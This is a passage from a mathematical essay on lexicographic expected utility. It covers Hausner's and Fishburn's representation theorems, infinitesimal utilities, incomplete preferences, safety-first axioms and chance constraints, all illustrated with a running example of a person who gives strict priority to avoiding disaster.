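The two columns rank all lotteries in the same way. The expected utility of the lottery with probability 0.9 of good and 0.1 of disaster changes from (-0.1, 9) to (-0.1, 31), but the lottery is still worse than modest. Disaster ties with poor for the lowest level 2 utility in the first column and has the highest in the second. Comparisons at level 2 are therefore meaningful only between outcomes that are equal at level 1, such as good, modest and poor. In both columns, modest lies four tenths of the way from poor to good.

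We can add a multiple of level 1 to level 2 without changing the person's preferences, but we can't add a multiple of level 2 to level 1. If we added a thousandth of level 2 to level 1, good would score 0.01 on level 1, modest 0.004 and disaster -1. The person would then prefer good with a 0.5 per cent risk of disaster to a sure modest outcome.

Shakerinava and colleagues use the same scheme, with (-1, 0) for the disaster and (0, u′) for a safe outcome of utility u′. A lottery's second entry is its expected utility given safety multiplied by the probability of safety, though they describe it as the expected utility given safety alone. For the lottery above, the second entry is 9, while the expected utility given safety is 10. Either number ranks lotteries correctly at level 2, where the probabilities of safety are equal, but only the second entry is linear in the probabilities.

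A rule can also look nonlinear and still fit the theorem. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, considers a person who prefers the gamble with the higher expected payment and, if these are equal, the one with the lower variance. The variance of a payment x is the expected value of x² minus the square of the expected value of x. If two gambles have equal expected payments, the second term is the same for both, so the gamble with the lower variance is the one with the lower expected value of x². The utilities x at level 1 and -x² at level 2 therefore represent this preference.

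Other measures of spread can violate independence. Suppose the person uses the average distance from the mean instead. Let p pay 1 or 3 with equal probability, and let q pay 0, 2 or 4 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Both have a mean of 2, and the average distance is 1 for p and 0.8 for q, so the person prefers q. Mixing each lottery equally with a sure payment of 4 raises both means to 3. The average distance is then 1 for the mixture with p and 1.2 for the mixture with q, so the person prefers the mixture with p.

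### Ruin and aspirations

Chipman's investor, who puts avoiding ruin before expected wealth, fits the theorem with two levels. In Blume and colleagues' version, the level 1 utility is 0 for ruin and 1 for any other wealth. The level 2 utility is -1 for ruin and otherwise rises with wealth.

A sure wealth of 3 has the list (1, 3). A gamble that leaves the investor with a wealth of 100 with probability 0.99 and ruins him with probability 0.01 has the list (0.99, 98.99), so he prefers the sure 3. But he prefers an even chance of 2 or 10, which has the list (1, 6), to the sure 3.

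In Chipman's other model, the investor first maximises the probability of reaching a target wealth, then breaks ties by maximising expected utility. Chipman offered it as an alternative to Friedman and Savage's explanation of why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

Suppose a woman has wealth of 50, including a house worth 40, and her target is 100. She can pay 1 for a ticket with a one in a thousand chance of winning 80, and another 1 to insure the house against a fire, which has a probability of 1 per cent. Both cost more than they pay out on average, which is 0.08 for the ticket and 0.4 for the insurance. Without the ticket she cannot reach 100. With the ticket alone she reaches it only if she wins and the house does not burn down, which has a probability of 0.00099. With both she reaches it whenever she wins, which has a probability of 0.001, so she buys both.

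The model explains the combination without any special assumption about how utility varies with wealth. But it also implies that she would pay as much as 29 for the insurance, because a win would still bring her to exactly 100. Few people would pay that much to cover an average loss of 0.4, so the strict priority on the target makes the model overstate what most people would pay.

### How preferences generate the levels

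Hausner's method does not construct the levels and, as Nakamura notes, does not generally show how many there are. Fishburn gave a more direct derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971). It starts from preference intervals. If x ≻ y, the interval from x to y contains every lottery that is at least as good as y and no better than x.

Nakamura, following a later book by Fishburn, shows that every interval has its own scale. For each lottery z in the interval, there is exactly one number λ such that a mixture of x and y is better than z if its weight on x is above λ and worse than z if the weight is below λ. Using λ as the value of z gives a linear scale that never puts a worse lottery above a better one, though it may give them the same value.

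For the cautious person, modest has the value 0.4 on the interval from good to poor. On the interval from good to disaster, good, modest and poor all have the value 1, because any mixture with a positive chance of disaster is worse than any of them. The scale on the first interval is her level 2 utility, and the scale on the second is her level 1 utility, apart from the choice of unit and starting point for each.

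Fishburn showed that preference intervals fall into classes and that these classes account for the levels. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, give a precise test for when one gap between lotteries belongs to a higher class than another. Suppose x ≻ y and s ≻ t. The gap between x and y is infinitely greater than the gap between s and t if

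ex + (1 - e)t ≻ ey + (1 - e)s for every e with 0 < e ≤ 1.

In words, any chance of getting x rather than y, however small, outweighs a nearly certain chance of getting s rather than t.

To compare the gap between modest and disaster with the gap between good and modest, let x and t be modest, y disaster and s good. The left side is then modest for certain, and the right side is a mixture of disaster and good. The cautious person prefers the left side for every positive e, so the first gap is infinitely greater. The good-modest and modest-poor gaps are in the same class. A chance e of good rather than modest outweighs a chance 1 - e of modest rather than poor only if e is above 0.4, and a chance e of modest rather than poor outweighs a chance 1 - e of good rather than modest only if e is above 0.6. She therefore has two classes of gaps and needs two levels.

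### Infinitely many outcomes

A finite list of expected utilities may not be enough when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are the number of days a machine runs before it fails for good. Its owner minimises the probability of zero days, then of exactly one day, then of exactly two, and so on. If each lottery has finitely many outcomes, these preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and the owner is never indifferent between two different lotteries.

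If K linear utilities represented these preferences, they would also represent them over lotteries on K + 2 of the outcomes. Those lotteries form a set of K + 1 dimensions. A tie at all K levels imposes only K linear equations, so some pairs of different lotteries would tie. But no two different lotteries tie under these preferences, so no finite number of linear utilities can represent them.

Some recent work omits this condition. The May 2025 version of a paper by Shakerinava and colleagues states Hausner's theorem with a finite number of levels for any set of outcomes. It then applies the theorem to the infinite set of sequences of events, with a further axiom called memorylessness. This axiom requires that placing the same event in front of every sequence either leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged or makes all lotteries equally good.

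The machine's owner is a counterexample to this theorem as stated. If the only event is a day on which the machine runs, adding a day at the start moves every comparison one place down the list without changing its result. The owner's preferences are therefore memoryless, but representing them still requires infinitely many levels.

Their other main results are less open to doubt. One assumes a fixed discount factor per step and holds if there are finitely many kinds of event. The utility of any sequence is then a weighted sum of the utilities of single events, so there cannot be more levels than kinds of event. Another assumes a single kind of disaster and continuity among safe lotteries, which limits the levels to two. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* also assumes continuity for only some lotteries, and deduces its representation for complete preferences directly from the von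 Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.

McCarthy and colleagues prove in general that complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence have a linear lexicographic representation. The levels may be infinite in number and come in any order, and there may be no first level. For example, a person might face an endless series of disasters, each infinitely worse than the one before, and compare two lotteries by the worst disaster whose probability differs between them. If each lottery has finitely many possible outcomes, only finitely many disasters can differ in probability, so she can compare any two lotteries. There is no first level because every disaster has a worse one that takes priority over it.

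An extra axiom can limit the number of levels. Fishburn used one, but Nakamura objects that it does not refer directly to preferences, and proposes one that does. Suppose x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ x₃ and every mixture of x₁ and x₃ is better than x₂. Then the step from x₁ to x₂ is infinitely greater than the step from x₂ to x₃. Nakamura's axiom for at most n levels rules out any descending series of n + 1 steps in which each step is infinitely greater than the next. For n = 1, the axiom is half of the strict form of continuity.

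Single lotteries can also have infinitely many possible outcomes. In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell (2020) uses a generalised independence axiom to prove a representation theorem for such lotteries. The lists may be transfinite, meaning they can continue beyond an infinite sequence of places, and their entries are bounded. Without a bound, an average may not exist. For example, if a lottery gives utility 2ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each outcome adds 1 to the average, so the sum is infinite.

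Chipman proved that, if lists may be transfinite, any complete and transitive preference has a lexicographic representation, whether or not it satisfies independence. To construct one, take the set of all options at least as good as x, for each option x, and arrange these sets in some fixed order. An option's list has a 1 for every set that contains it and a 0 for every other set. The better of two options belongs to every set that contains the worse option, and to at least one more, so its list ranks higher. Independence makes the entries linear, and therefore makes them expected utilities.

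### A single utility with infinitesimal values

A single utility can replace the list if its values can include infinitesimals. The hyperreal numbers include the real numbers along with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, shows that if ε is a positive infinitesimal, the number r + εs orders pairs (r, s) lexicographically. If two pairs differ in the first entry, that difference is a nonzero real number, which is larger in size than any infinitesimal difference from the second entry. Three levels need a further term in ε², and so on.

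Infinitesimals are consistent with ordinary arithmetic. To show this, we can start with all the true first-order statements about the real numbers and add, for each real number r, the statement that c is greater than r. Any finite set of these statements can be true together, because a large enough real number can serve as c. By the compactness theorem, there is a number system in which all of them are true, and in that system 1/c is a positive infinitesimal.

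In the running example, the utilities become 10ε for good, 4ε for modest, 0 for poor and -1 for disaster. A mixture of good with a risk e of disaster has expected utility 10ε(1 - e) - e. This is negative for every positive real e, so the cautious person prefers even the poor outcome to this mixture. Dividing all the utilities by ε restores the values 10, 4 and 0 and gives disaster the value -1/ε, which is an infinite version of the finite penalty M.

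The single number lets us calculate expected utilities in the usual way. It also works better than the symbol ∞, as Chen and Rubio (2020) explain in *Surreal Decisions*. Suppose two gambles on a coin toss both give infinite utility on heads, but on tails the first gives 10,000 and the second gives nothing. With ∞, both gambles have the same expected utility, ∞, although the first is better on tails. If heads brings an infinite good and tails an infinite evil, the expected utility is ∞ - ∞, which is undefined.

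Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers, John Conway's number system, which contains all the real numbers and the infinite number ω. In this system, ω - ω is 0, and the first two gambles have the values 0.5ω + 5,000 and 0.5ω, so the first is better. Two-level lists give these gambles the values (0.5, 5,000) and (0.5, 0) and rank them the same way, so these examples do not favour surreal numbers over lists.

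The two approaches differ when probabilities can be infinitesimal as well. Chen and Rubio prove a surreal version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in which mixtures may have surreal weights. Continuity then holds in a modified form. The cautious person is indifferent between modest and a mixture of good and disaster when 10ε(1 - e) - e = 4ε, which gives

e = 6ε/(1 + 10ε).

This risk is infinitesimal, and she would accept any smaller one. Someone who refuses every positive chance of disaster, even an infinitesimal one, still needs a list. The exact threshold also depends on ε, and choices between lotteries with real probabilities can't determine ε, because every positive infinitesimal value gives the same ranking of those lotteries.

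This is a gain only if infinitesimal probabilities mean something. Chen and Rubio describe a man, Blaise, who has a free ticket that may bring him salvation and would not sell it at any price. After seeing a lot of evidence that the ticket is fake, he would sell it for some sum of money but would not give it away. They argue that if salvation is infinitely valuable, his probability that the ticket is genuine must have become infinitesimal. A two-level list with real probabilities cannot describe this change, since he would refuse every price unless the probability were exactly zero. Alternatively, he may no longer value salvation infinitely. Chen and Rubio limit their theory to finitely many possible states of the world because the mathematics for infinitely many is still being developed.

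### Incomplete preferences

A person may be unable to compare some lotteries. Suppose she is unsure whether avoiding disaster has strict priority or deserves only a penalty of 5,990, and she prefers one lottery to another only if it is better on both views. At a 1 per cent risk of disaster, the modest outcome is better than the gamble for good on both views. At a 0.01 per cent risk, the modest outcome is still better on the strict view, but on the penalty view the gamble has an expected utility of 9.4 against 4 for the modest outcome, so she prefers neither. She is not indifferent, because she would be indifferent only if the two options ranked equally on both views.

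McCarthy and colleagues prove that for every incomplete preference satisfying transitivity and independence, there is a family of ranked lists of linear utilities, possibly infinite, such that p ≽ q exactly when p ranks at least as high as q on every list in the family. Independence here includes the requirement that if one mixture is at least as good as another, this remains true when the lottery common to both is removed. The theorem supplies the many-dimensional utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned without giving details.

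The proof fills in the missing comparisons. If a person cannot compare p and q, one can add a preference for either over the other, along with everything that independence and transitivity then imply, without contradiction. Continuing this process leads to a complete preference, which has its own ranked list. Different additions lead to different complete preferences, and the original comparisons are exactly those on which all the complete preferences agree.

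Earlier results were more limited. Fishburn showed in 1982 that, for finitely many outcomes, a ranked list can respect all of a person's strict preferences. But such a list also ranks lotteries that she cannot compare, so one cannot recover her preferences from it. In 2016, Borie gave a full representation for finitely many outcomes.

A more familiar approach, which McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) study, represents incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. No set of ordinary real-valued expected utilities, however large, can express a strict priority. The cautious person prefers modest to good with any positive risk of disaster, so every function in the set would have to value modest at least as highly as each of these gambles. As the risk approaches zero, the value of the gamble approaches that of good. Every function would therefore value modest at least as highly as good,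 and she would have to weakly prefer modest to good.

Incompleteness also makes continuity harder to defend. The 2017 paper considers two conditions that express the idea behind continuity. One requires that if x ≻ y, then x remains better than y after mixing with a small enough amount of any third lottery. The other requires that if every mixture of x and y with a positive weight on x is better than z, then y is at least as good as z. Together with independence, these two conditions imply completeness. Someone who accepts independence but thinks a reasonable person can leave some lotteries unranked must therefore reject at least one of the two conditions, even if she gives nothing strict priority.

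## Where expected utility still holds: reasoning within a level

The cautious person violates continuity, but she can still use ordinary expected utility for much of her reasoning. One might say that her preferences fit the theory locally but not globally. "Locally" could mean that she compares only lotteries with no chance of disaster, only lotteries that tie at every higher level, or all lotteries but only by their level 1 values.

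### Safe lotteries

Lotteries over good, modest and poor all have a level 1 value of 0, so she ranks them by their expected utility at level 2. Her preferences among them satisfy all four axioms. For example, she finds modest exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.4 chance of good and a 0.6 chance of poor.

Ties like this one let an interviewer measure her level 2 utility in the usual way. Suppose he sets good at 10 and poor at 0 and wants to place a new safe outcome on the scale. He offers her a choice between that outcome and a gamble on good or poor. If she takes the gamble when the chance of good is 0.8 but not when it is 0.6, the new outcome has a utility between 6 and 8, and further questions narrow the range.

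The gambles must not include disaster. All safe outcomes have the same value on the scale from good to disaster, so an interviewer who used disaster as the bad prize and assumed continuity would conclude that the agent values them practically equally.

### Lotteries with equal risk

Continuity also holds among lotteries that carry, say, a 10 per cent risk of disaster. They tie at level 1, so their ranking depends on level 2, and a mixture of any two also carries a 10 per cent risk. If the other 90 per cent is the probability of good, modest or poor, the level 2 values are 9, 3.6 and 0. The middle lottery is again as good as a mixture of the other two, with weight 0.4 on the best and 0.6 on the worst. Independence guarantees this, because each of the three lotteries mixes a sure outcome with disaster in the same proportion.

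The set of all lotteries therefore divides into slices, one for each probability of disaster, and level 2 is an expected utility on every slice. Fishburn derived the same structure from preferences alone. Nakamura reports that each of Fishburn's classes of preference intervals determines a set of lotteries, and that any two of these sets are either disjoint or nested. For the cautious person, one set contains every lottery, and each slice with a probability of disaster below one is a smaller set inside it.

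Comparisons at equal risk can measure more than comparisons between safe lotteries. Suppose a fifth outcome, a partial disaster, has the list (-0.3, 5), which the interviewer does not know. He first offers her gambles between good and disaster. She prefers the gamble to the partial disaster when the chance of full disaster is below 0.3, and the partial disaster when it is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3 the gamble has the list (-0.3, 7), so she prefers it and there is no tie. The interviewer can still conclude that the partial disaster's level 1 value is -0.3, because Nakamura's scale depends only on where her preference switches.

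He then holds the risk of full disaster at 0.3 and varies the rest of the gamble. When the probabilities are 0.5 for good, 0.2 for poor and 0.3 for disaster, the gamble's list is (-0.3, 5), and she is indifferent between this gamble and the partial disaster. The partial disaster therefore has a level 2 value of 5, with full disaster set to 0 at that level by convention.

The second step works only if the first was exact. If the interviewer puts the switch at 0.299, every gamble he offers in the second step is safer than the partial disaster, so she accepts them all. If he puts it at 0.301, she rejects them all. Either way he learns nothing about level 2. But among safe outcomes, small errors in the answers cause only small errors in the utilities. *Structuring and Assessing Linear Lexicographic Utility* (LaValle and Fishburn, 1996) outlines a way to assess a full list of utilities for people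 whose preferences lack continuity.

### Level 1 on its own

Suppose we ignore level 2 and rank all lotteries over the original four outcomes by their probability of disaster, lower being better. This ranking satisfies all four axioms because minus the probability of disaster is a linear utility. Good, modest and disaster are no longer a counterexample to continuity, because the axiom applies only to three strictly ranked lotteries, and good and modest now tie.

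The level 1 ranking differs from her preference, since she always chooses good over modest but level 1 ranks them equally. We can still recover the level 1 ranking from her choices. One lottery beats another at level 1 if she would still prefer it with a small enough risk of disaster added. For example, she prefers the poor outcome to a lottery with probability 0.9 of good and 0.1 of disaster, and she would still prefer the poor outcome if it carried a 5 per cent risk of disaster. But she would no longer prefer good to modest if good carried any risk of disaster, however small.

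### Why a tie at level 1 may not be enough

If preferences have only two levels, options that tie at level 1 can be compared by a single expected utility. A third level leaves two expected utilities to consider in order after such a tie, which violates continuity as before. For example, someone who puts avoiding disaster first, avoiding injury second and everything else third would, among options with the same chance of disaster, accept no increase in the chance of injury for any gain at the third level.

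| Outcome | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Modest | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Injury | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| Disaster | -1 | 0 | 0 |

Good, modest and injury all tie at level 1. He prefers good to modest and modest to injury, but any mixture of good and injury with a positive chance of injury is worse than modest. Continuity therefore fails even among lotteries with no chance of disaster, and it fails in the same way among lotteries that all carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster.

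When two lotteries tie at level 1 and differ at level 2, the one with the higher expected utility at level 2 is preferred. If they also tie at level 2, the ranking depends on level 3. To restore continuity, we can compare only lotteries that have the same probability of disaster and the same probability of injury, which leaves only level 3. Or we can ignore level 3 and rank lotteries with equal risk of disaster by their risk of injury alone. In general, a tie at all the levels above a given one restores expected utility only if that level is the last or we ignore the levels below it.

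In Fishburn's picture, each slice of lotteries with equal risk of disaster now contains further slices, one for each probability of injury. Three steps down from the good outcome also show the three levels: moving 0.1 of probability from good to disaster, then 0.1 from good to injury, then 0.1 from good to modest. Each step makes the lottery worse, but the first loss is infinitely greater than the second, and the second is infinitely greater than the third. Nakamura's axiom for at most two levels rules out three such steps, so this person violates it.

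### Why "local" does not mean "nearby"

The cautious person's preferences violate continuity in every neighbourhood of lotteries, however small, so considering only very similar lotteries does not remove the problem.

Take any lottery q that gives all four outcomes of the running example positive probability, and let t be a positive number smaller than the probabilities of good and poor under q. Let p be q with probability t moved from poor to good, and let r be q with probability t moved from good to disaster. Then p and q carry the same risk, and p is better at level 2 by 10t. The lottery r carries slightly more risk than either. She therefore ranks them p ≻ q ≻ r.

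The probability of disaster in the mixture ap + (1 - a)r exceeds that in q by (1 - a)t, so the mixture is worse than q whenever a is less than 1. When a is 1, the mixture is p, which is better than q. No mixture ties with q, so the three lotteries violate continuity. The probabilities in p and r differ from those in q by at most t, and t can be as small as we like.

For example, let q give each outcome a probability of 0.25, and let t be 0.001.

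| Lottery | Good | Modest | Poor | Disaster | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.251 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.25 | (-0.25, 3.51) |
| q | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (-0.25, 3.5) |
| r | 0.249 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.251 | (-0.251, 3.49) |

The same holds for lotteries that exclude some outcomes. For example, any neighbourhood of the sure good outcome contains lotteries that give every other outcome a tiny positive probability, and we can repeat the argument around one of those. The proof also works for any ranked list of linear utilities with at least two levels, none of them redundant. It requires one small shift in the probabilities that raises level 2 without changing level 1, and another that lowers level 1.

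Whether continuity holds therefore depends on which probabilities differ between lotteries, not on how much they differ. Two lotteries with a 25 per cent risk of disaster may have very different chances of the good and poor outcomes, but continuity still holds among all lotteries with that same risk of disaster.

Knoblauch (2003), in *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences*, uses "local" in another sense, in which the preference determines what counts as a neighbourhood. The lotteries ranked strictly between two others form a neighbourhood of each lottery in that set. If the two outer lotteries carry the same risk of disaster, so does every lottery between them. Some neighbourhoods therefore lie entirely inside one slice, where level 2 is a utility function.

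This does not work at the edges of a slice. The best lottery with a 10 per cent risk assigns the remaining 90 per cent to good, and every better lottery carries less risk. Any neighbourhood of this lottery therefore includes lotteries from uncountably many slices, and no utility function can represent her preferences among them. Knoblauch proves that a preference with a finite lexicographic representation has one that is continuous in this sense of neighbourhood if and only if every option has some neighbourhood on which a utility function exists. The cautious person's preference therefore has no such continuous representation, even though her expected utilities at both levels vary smoothly with the probabilities.

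### Theorems that assume continuity on a subset

Hausner's theorem drops continuity altogether. Another approach is to assume continuity where it seems plausible and add an assumption about the outcomes that violate it. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* does this for infinitely good outcomes. Its main historical example is Pascal's wager, in which any chance of salvation outweighs every worldly good. It also mentions a commander who should risk nearly everything to win a war, and all his supplies to save his men.

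The theorem distinguishes ordinary outcomes from n special outcomes x₁, ..., xₙ, each better than the one before. Completeness, transitivity and independence hold for all lotteries. Continuity holds for lotteries over ordinary outcomes, which form a convex set, meaning that mixtures of its members stay inside it. Finally, each special outcome xₖ is incommensurably preferable to everything below it. If y and z are any ordinary outcomes or lower special outcomes, then

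qxₖ + (1 - q)z ≻ y for every q with 0 < q ≤ 1.

These conditions hold if and only if a ranked list of n + 1 linear utilities of the following form represents the preference. The first entry is the probability of xₙ, followed by the probability of xₙ₋₁, and so on down to x₁. The last entry is what the ordinary outcomes contribute to expected utility. For the commander, the list would be the probability of victory, then the probability of saving his men without victory, then the expected value of everything else.

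A second version of the theorem does not assume completeness. Like Fishburn's 1982 result, it gives lists that respect the person's preferences but also rank lotteries that she cannot compare.

Shakerinava and colleagues make parallel assumptions about an outcome that is infinitely bad. Write D for the disaster, and call every outcome that is not exactly as bad as D safe. In symbols, their Safety First axiom requires that, for all lotteries p and q over safe outcomes,

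q ≻ eD + (1 - e)p for every e with 0 < e ≤ 1.

They assume continuity only for lotteries over safe outcomes, and they assume that at least two safe outcomes are not equally good. Any lottery other than D itself is uniquely described by its probability of safety α and a lottery p over safe outcomes, which is what the person faces if disaster does not happen. For example, a lottery with probability 1/2 of good, 1/6 of poor and 1/3 of disaster has α = 2/3, and its p is a 3/4 chance of good and a 1/4 chance of poor.

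Their theorem is that a person compares lotteries by the pair

(probability of safety, expected utility given safety),

in lexicographic order. The lottery in the example has the pair (2/3, 7.5). Multiplying the second entry by the first gives the linear level 2 value, 5.

We have to prove that the safer of two lotteries is always preferred, even when both carry some risk of disaster. Suppose one lottery gives poor with probability 0.9 and disaster with probability 0.1, and another gives good with probability 0.8 and disaster with probability 0.2. Both contain a 0.1 chance of disaster. Independence lets us remove it from each and rescale the rest, which leaves a comparison between poor for certain and a lottery with probability 8/9 of good and 1/9 of disaster. Poor is better by Safety First, so the first lottery is better too. When two lotteries carry equal risks of disaster, we can use independence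 to remove disaster from both, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies to the safe lotteries that remain.

Shakerinava and colleagues cite only Safety First for the case of unequal risks, but that case also requires the independence axiom. An agent who refuses a risk of disaster only when a safe option is available satisfies Safety First but does not always choose the safer of two risky lotteries.

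If we set n to 1 and reverse the direction of preference, the condition of incommensurable preference becomes Safety First, and the older theorem yields the same two-level representation. Shakerinava and colleagues go further by extending their theorem to sequences of events, but the older theorem is more general in allowing any finite number of special outcomes. With the signs reversed, it covers a person who puts avoiding disaster above avoiding injury, and avoiding injury above everything else.

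Unlike Hausner's theorem, both theorems fix the maximum number of levels in advance. They do this by giving each special outcome its own level, which excludes some simple preferences. For example, the partial disaster with the list (-0.3, 5) counts as safe under the definition above because it is not as bad as D. Safety First then requires the cautious person to prefer the partial disaster for certain to any risk of the full one. But she prefers a 10 per cent risk of full disaster, with a good outcome otherwise, because -0.1 is greater than -0.3.

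Treating the partial disaster as a second special outcome doesn't help, because the full disaster would then have to be infinitely worse than the partial one. The same problem arises for someone who first minimises the expected number of deaths and then considers money, because two deaths are worse than one but not infinitely worse. Hausner's theorem covers these preferences using two levels.

### Strong preferences in a context

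We could also keep continuity and change what the axioms are about. The pseudonymous writer Academian proposed this in *VNM expected utility theory*, a 2010 essay on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. On its strictest reading, continuity requires anyone who prefers green socks to red ones to be willing to give up some small chance of immortality for the green pair. Academian denies that rationality requires this.

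The essay proposes that "preference" in the axioms should mean strong preference in a given context. A context is a set of possible outcomes, and a preference is strong if it is "comparable in some non-zero ratio to the strongest preferences in the context". Indifference then means only that a person has no preference strong enough to matter in that context, so someone who is indifferent between green socks and another pair may still choose the green ones every time.

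The essay leaves this definition informal, but the running example suggests an exact version. We can call the cautious person's preference for one outcome over another strong if she would accept some positive chance of the worst outcome in the context to get the better one. When the context contains only safe outcomes, the worst is poor. She would accept any chance of poor below 60 per cent to get good rather than modest, so her preference is strong. When the context also includes disaster, she would accept no chance of disaster to get good rather than modest, so her preference is no longer strong. The axioms then describe her level 1 ranking in the larger context and her level 2 utility in the smaller one.

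Outcomes within a large context can differ in utility. In the essay's example, a person must gamble between extinction by nuclear war and extinction by asteroids. She can assign them different finite utilities and weigh their probabilities against each other, while refusing any added risk of either for socks or ice cream. The single-disaster theorem excludes this structure.

This reading reconciles the cautious person with the axioms without changing any of her choices, but the theorem then explains fewer of them. In the large context, her utility function gives good, modest and poor the same value, so it cannot explain why she always takes good. The contextual reading also departs from the ordinary theory, because adding disaster to the list of outcomes removes all the utility differences between the safe ones, whereas in the ordinary theory a new outcome leaves the relative utilities of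 the old ones unchanged.

The essay also applies this reading to a familiar objection to independence. A parent is indifferent between giving a car to her son and giving it to her daughter, but she would rather toss a coin, because that is fair. Independence requires her to be indifferent between the toss and giving the car to either child outright. The essay replies that her preference for the toss may be weak. She might, for instance, refuse a toss with a 2 per cent chance that neither child gets the car.

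This defends independence only for her strong preferences. Her complete ranking still puts the coin toss above both of the lotteries it mixes, which no ranked list of linear utilities can represent. The contextual reading is therefore more permissive than Hausner's theorem, which requires every level to be an expected utility.

According to the essay, lower levels are likely to matter only rarely, because a person should keep thinking as long as she might still discover which option is better for her most important aims. As an exception, the essay describes a buyer with seconds left to bid in one of two auctions for socks of different colours. If she cannot tell which colour gives her the better chance of immortality, she may as well choose the one she likes.

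However, being unable to tell two risks apart is different from knowing that they are equal, and a person who treats indistinguishable risks as equal can violate transitivity. Suppose she disregards any difference in risk below one in a million. She can choose modest or one of two lotteries. The first lottery has a risk of 0.8 in a million and a level 2 value of 5, and the second has a risk of 1.6 in a million and a level 2 value of 6. She prefers the first lottery to modest and the second lottery to the first, because each difference in risk is too small to count and she therefore goes by level 2 value. But she prefers modest to the second lottery, because that difference in risk is large enough to count, so her preferences form a cycle.

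## Constraints that must hold with probability one

Engineers and planners often express a strict priority as a constraint. They rule out every plan that carries any chance of disaster, then choose the best of the rest. This is a probability-one constraint, meaning that an option is acceptable only if its probability of violation is zero. It resembles the cautious person's preference, but differs when every option carries some risk, because the constraint then leaves no acceptable option.

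The planner's rule, here called the filter, discards every option with a positive probability of violation and maximises expected utility among the rest. The lexicographic rule minimises the probability of violation, then maximises expected utility among the options that tie. If the menu contains a zero-risk option, both rules keep only the zero-risk options and select the one with the highest expected utility. For example, both rules select modest from a menu of modest, poor and a lottery Q that gives good with probability 0.9 and disaster with probability 0.1.

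Now suppose the only options are Q and a lottery R with even chances of good and disaster. The filter discards both and gives no guidance. The lexicographic rule chooses Q because its risk of disaster is 0.1 rather than 0.5. With infinitely many options, both rules can fail to produce a choice. If the options are lotteries over good and disaster, with a risk of disaster of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the filter discards them all. The lexicographic rule can still rank any two, but it finds no best option because there is always a safer one.

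### Ranking the options that carry risk

The filter needs a fallback for menus without a zero-risk option. An obvious one is to drop the constraint for those menus and maximise level 2 value. The resulting ranking places every zero-risk lottery above every other lottery and orders the lotteries within each group by level 2 value. This ranking is complete and transitive, but it violates independence.

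Under this ranking modest beats Q, because Q carries risk. But mixing each of them in equal parts with R gives these lotteries:

| Lottery | Good | Modest | Disaster | Level 2 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Half modest, half R | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| Half Q, half R | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 7 |

Both mixtures carry risk, so their ranking depends on the level 2 values. The mixture with Q has the higher value, 7 against 4.5, which reverses the ranking. The lexicographic rule still favours the mixture with modest, since 0.25 is less than 0.3.

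The fallback also needs a level 2 utility for disaster, which the cautious person could set at any number. If it is -M instead of the table's 0, the mixtures are worth 4.5 - 0.25M and 7 - 0.3M, and the reversal disappears once M reaches 50. But the reversal returns if Q's risk of disaster is smaller, because for any M there is a risk small enough to leave Q's level 2 value above 4.

Leaving the risky lotteries unranked violates independence, and so does ranking them all as equally bad. Good is better than modest, so independence requires an equal mixture of good and disaster to be better than an equal mixture of modest and disaster. Both mixtures carry risk, so neither approach ranks the first above the second.

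The lexicographic rule is the only ranking of all lotteries that agrees with the filter and satisfies independence. Independence lets us cancel the probability of disaster that two lotteries share, as in the proof of the Safety First theorem. This leaves a zero-risk lottery and a risky one if their risks differ, or two zero-risk lotteries if their risks are equal, and the filter ranks either pair.

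### A positive limit on risk

A chance constraint is more lenient and requires only that the probability of violation not exceed a stated positive limit. Suppose a person sets the limit at 0.05 and maximises level 2 value among the acceptable options. He prefers modest to a gamble with probability 0.94 of good and 0.06 of disaster, because the gamble exceeds the limit. If we mix each option in equal parts with modest, modest is unchanged, with a value of 4. The mixed gamble has a 0.03 probability of disaster and a value of 6.7, so it is acceptable and he prefers it.

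Changing the fallback cannot repair this, because the modest option is acceptable throughout. The problem arises because mixing an unacceptable gamble with the modest option can produce a gamble whose risk is within the limit. This cannot happen when the limit is zero, since a mixture has zero risk only if both its parts do.

The chance constraint also violates continuity. A lottery with probability 0.95 of good and 0.05 of disaster is just acceptable, and its value of 9.5 makes it better than modest. Adding any additional chance of disaster puts it over the limit and makes it worse than modest.

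Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, points out that a fixed limit on the probability of ruin contradicts both axioms, and credits Borch with observing that no utility function can represent such preferences. This is right for expected utility functions. But if the person regards all unacceptable lotteries as equally bad, a real-valued function can represent his ranking by assigning each acceptable lottery its level 2 value and every other lottery -1.

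| Rule | Completeness | Transitivity | Independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Filter, risky lotteries unranked | No | Yes | No | No |
| Filter, risky lotteries ordered by level 2 value | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chance constraint, unacceptable lotteries tied | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Finite penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Blume and colleagues note that a lexicographic order can represent any preference defined by whether a constraint is met. For the 5 per cent limit, the list would begin with 1 for an acceptable lottery and 0 for an unacceptable one. That first entry is not an expected utility, because Modest has a 1 and the gamble with a 6 per cent risk has a 0, but an equal mixture of the two has a 1, where an expected utility would be one half. Hausner's theorem therefore does not cover this order, even though it is lexicographic.

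### When information does harm

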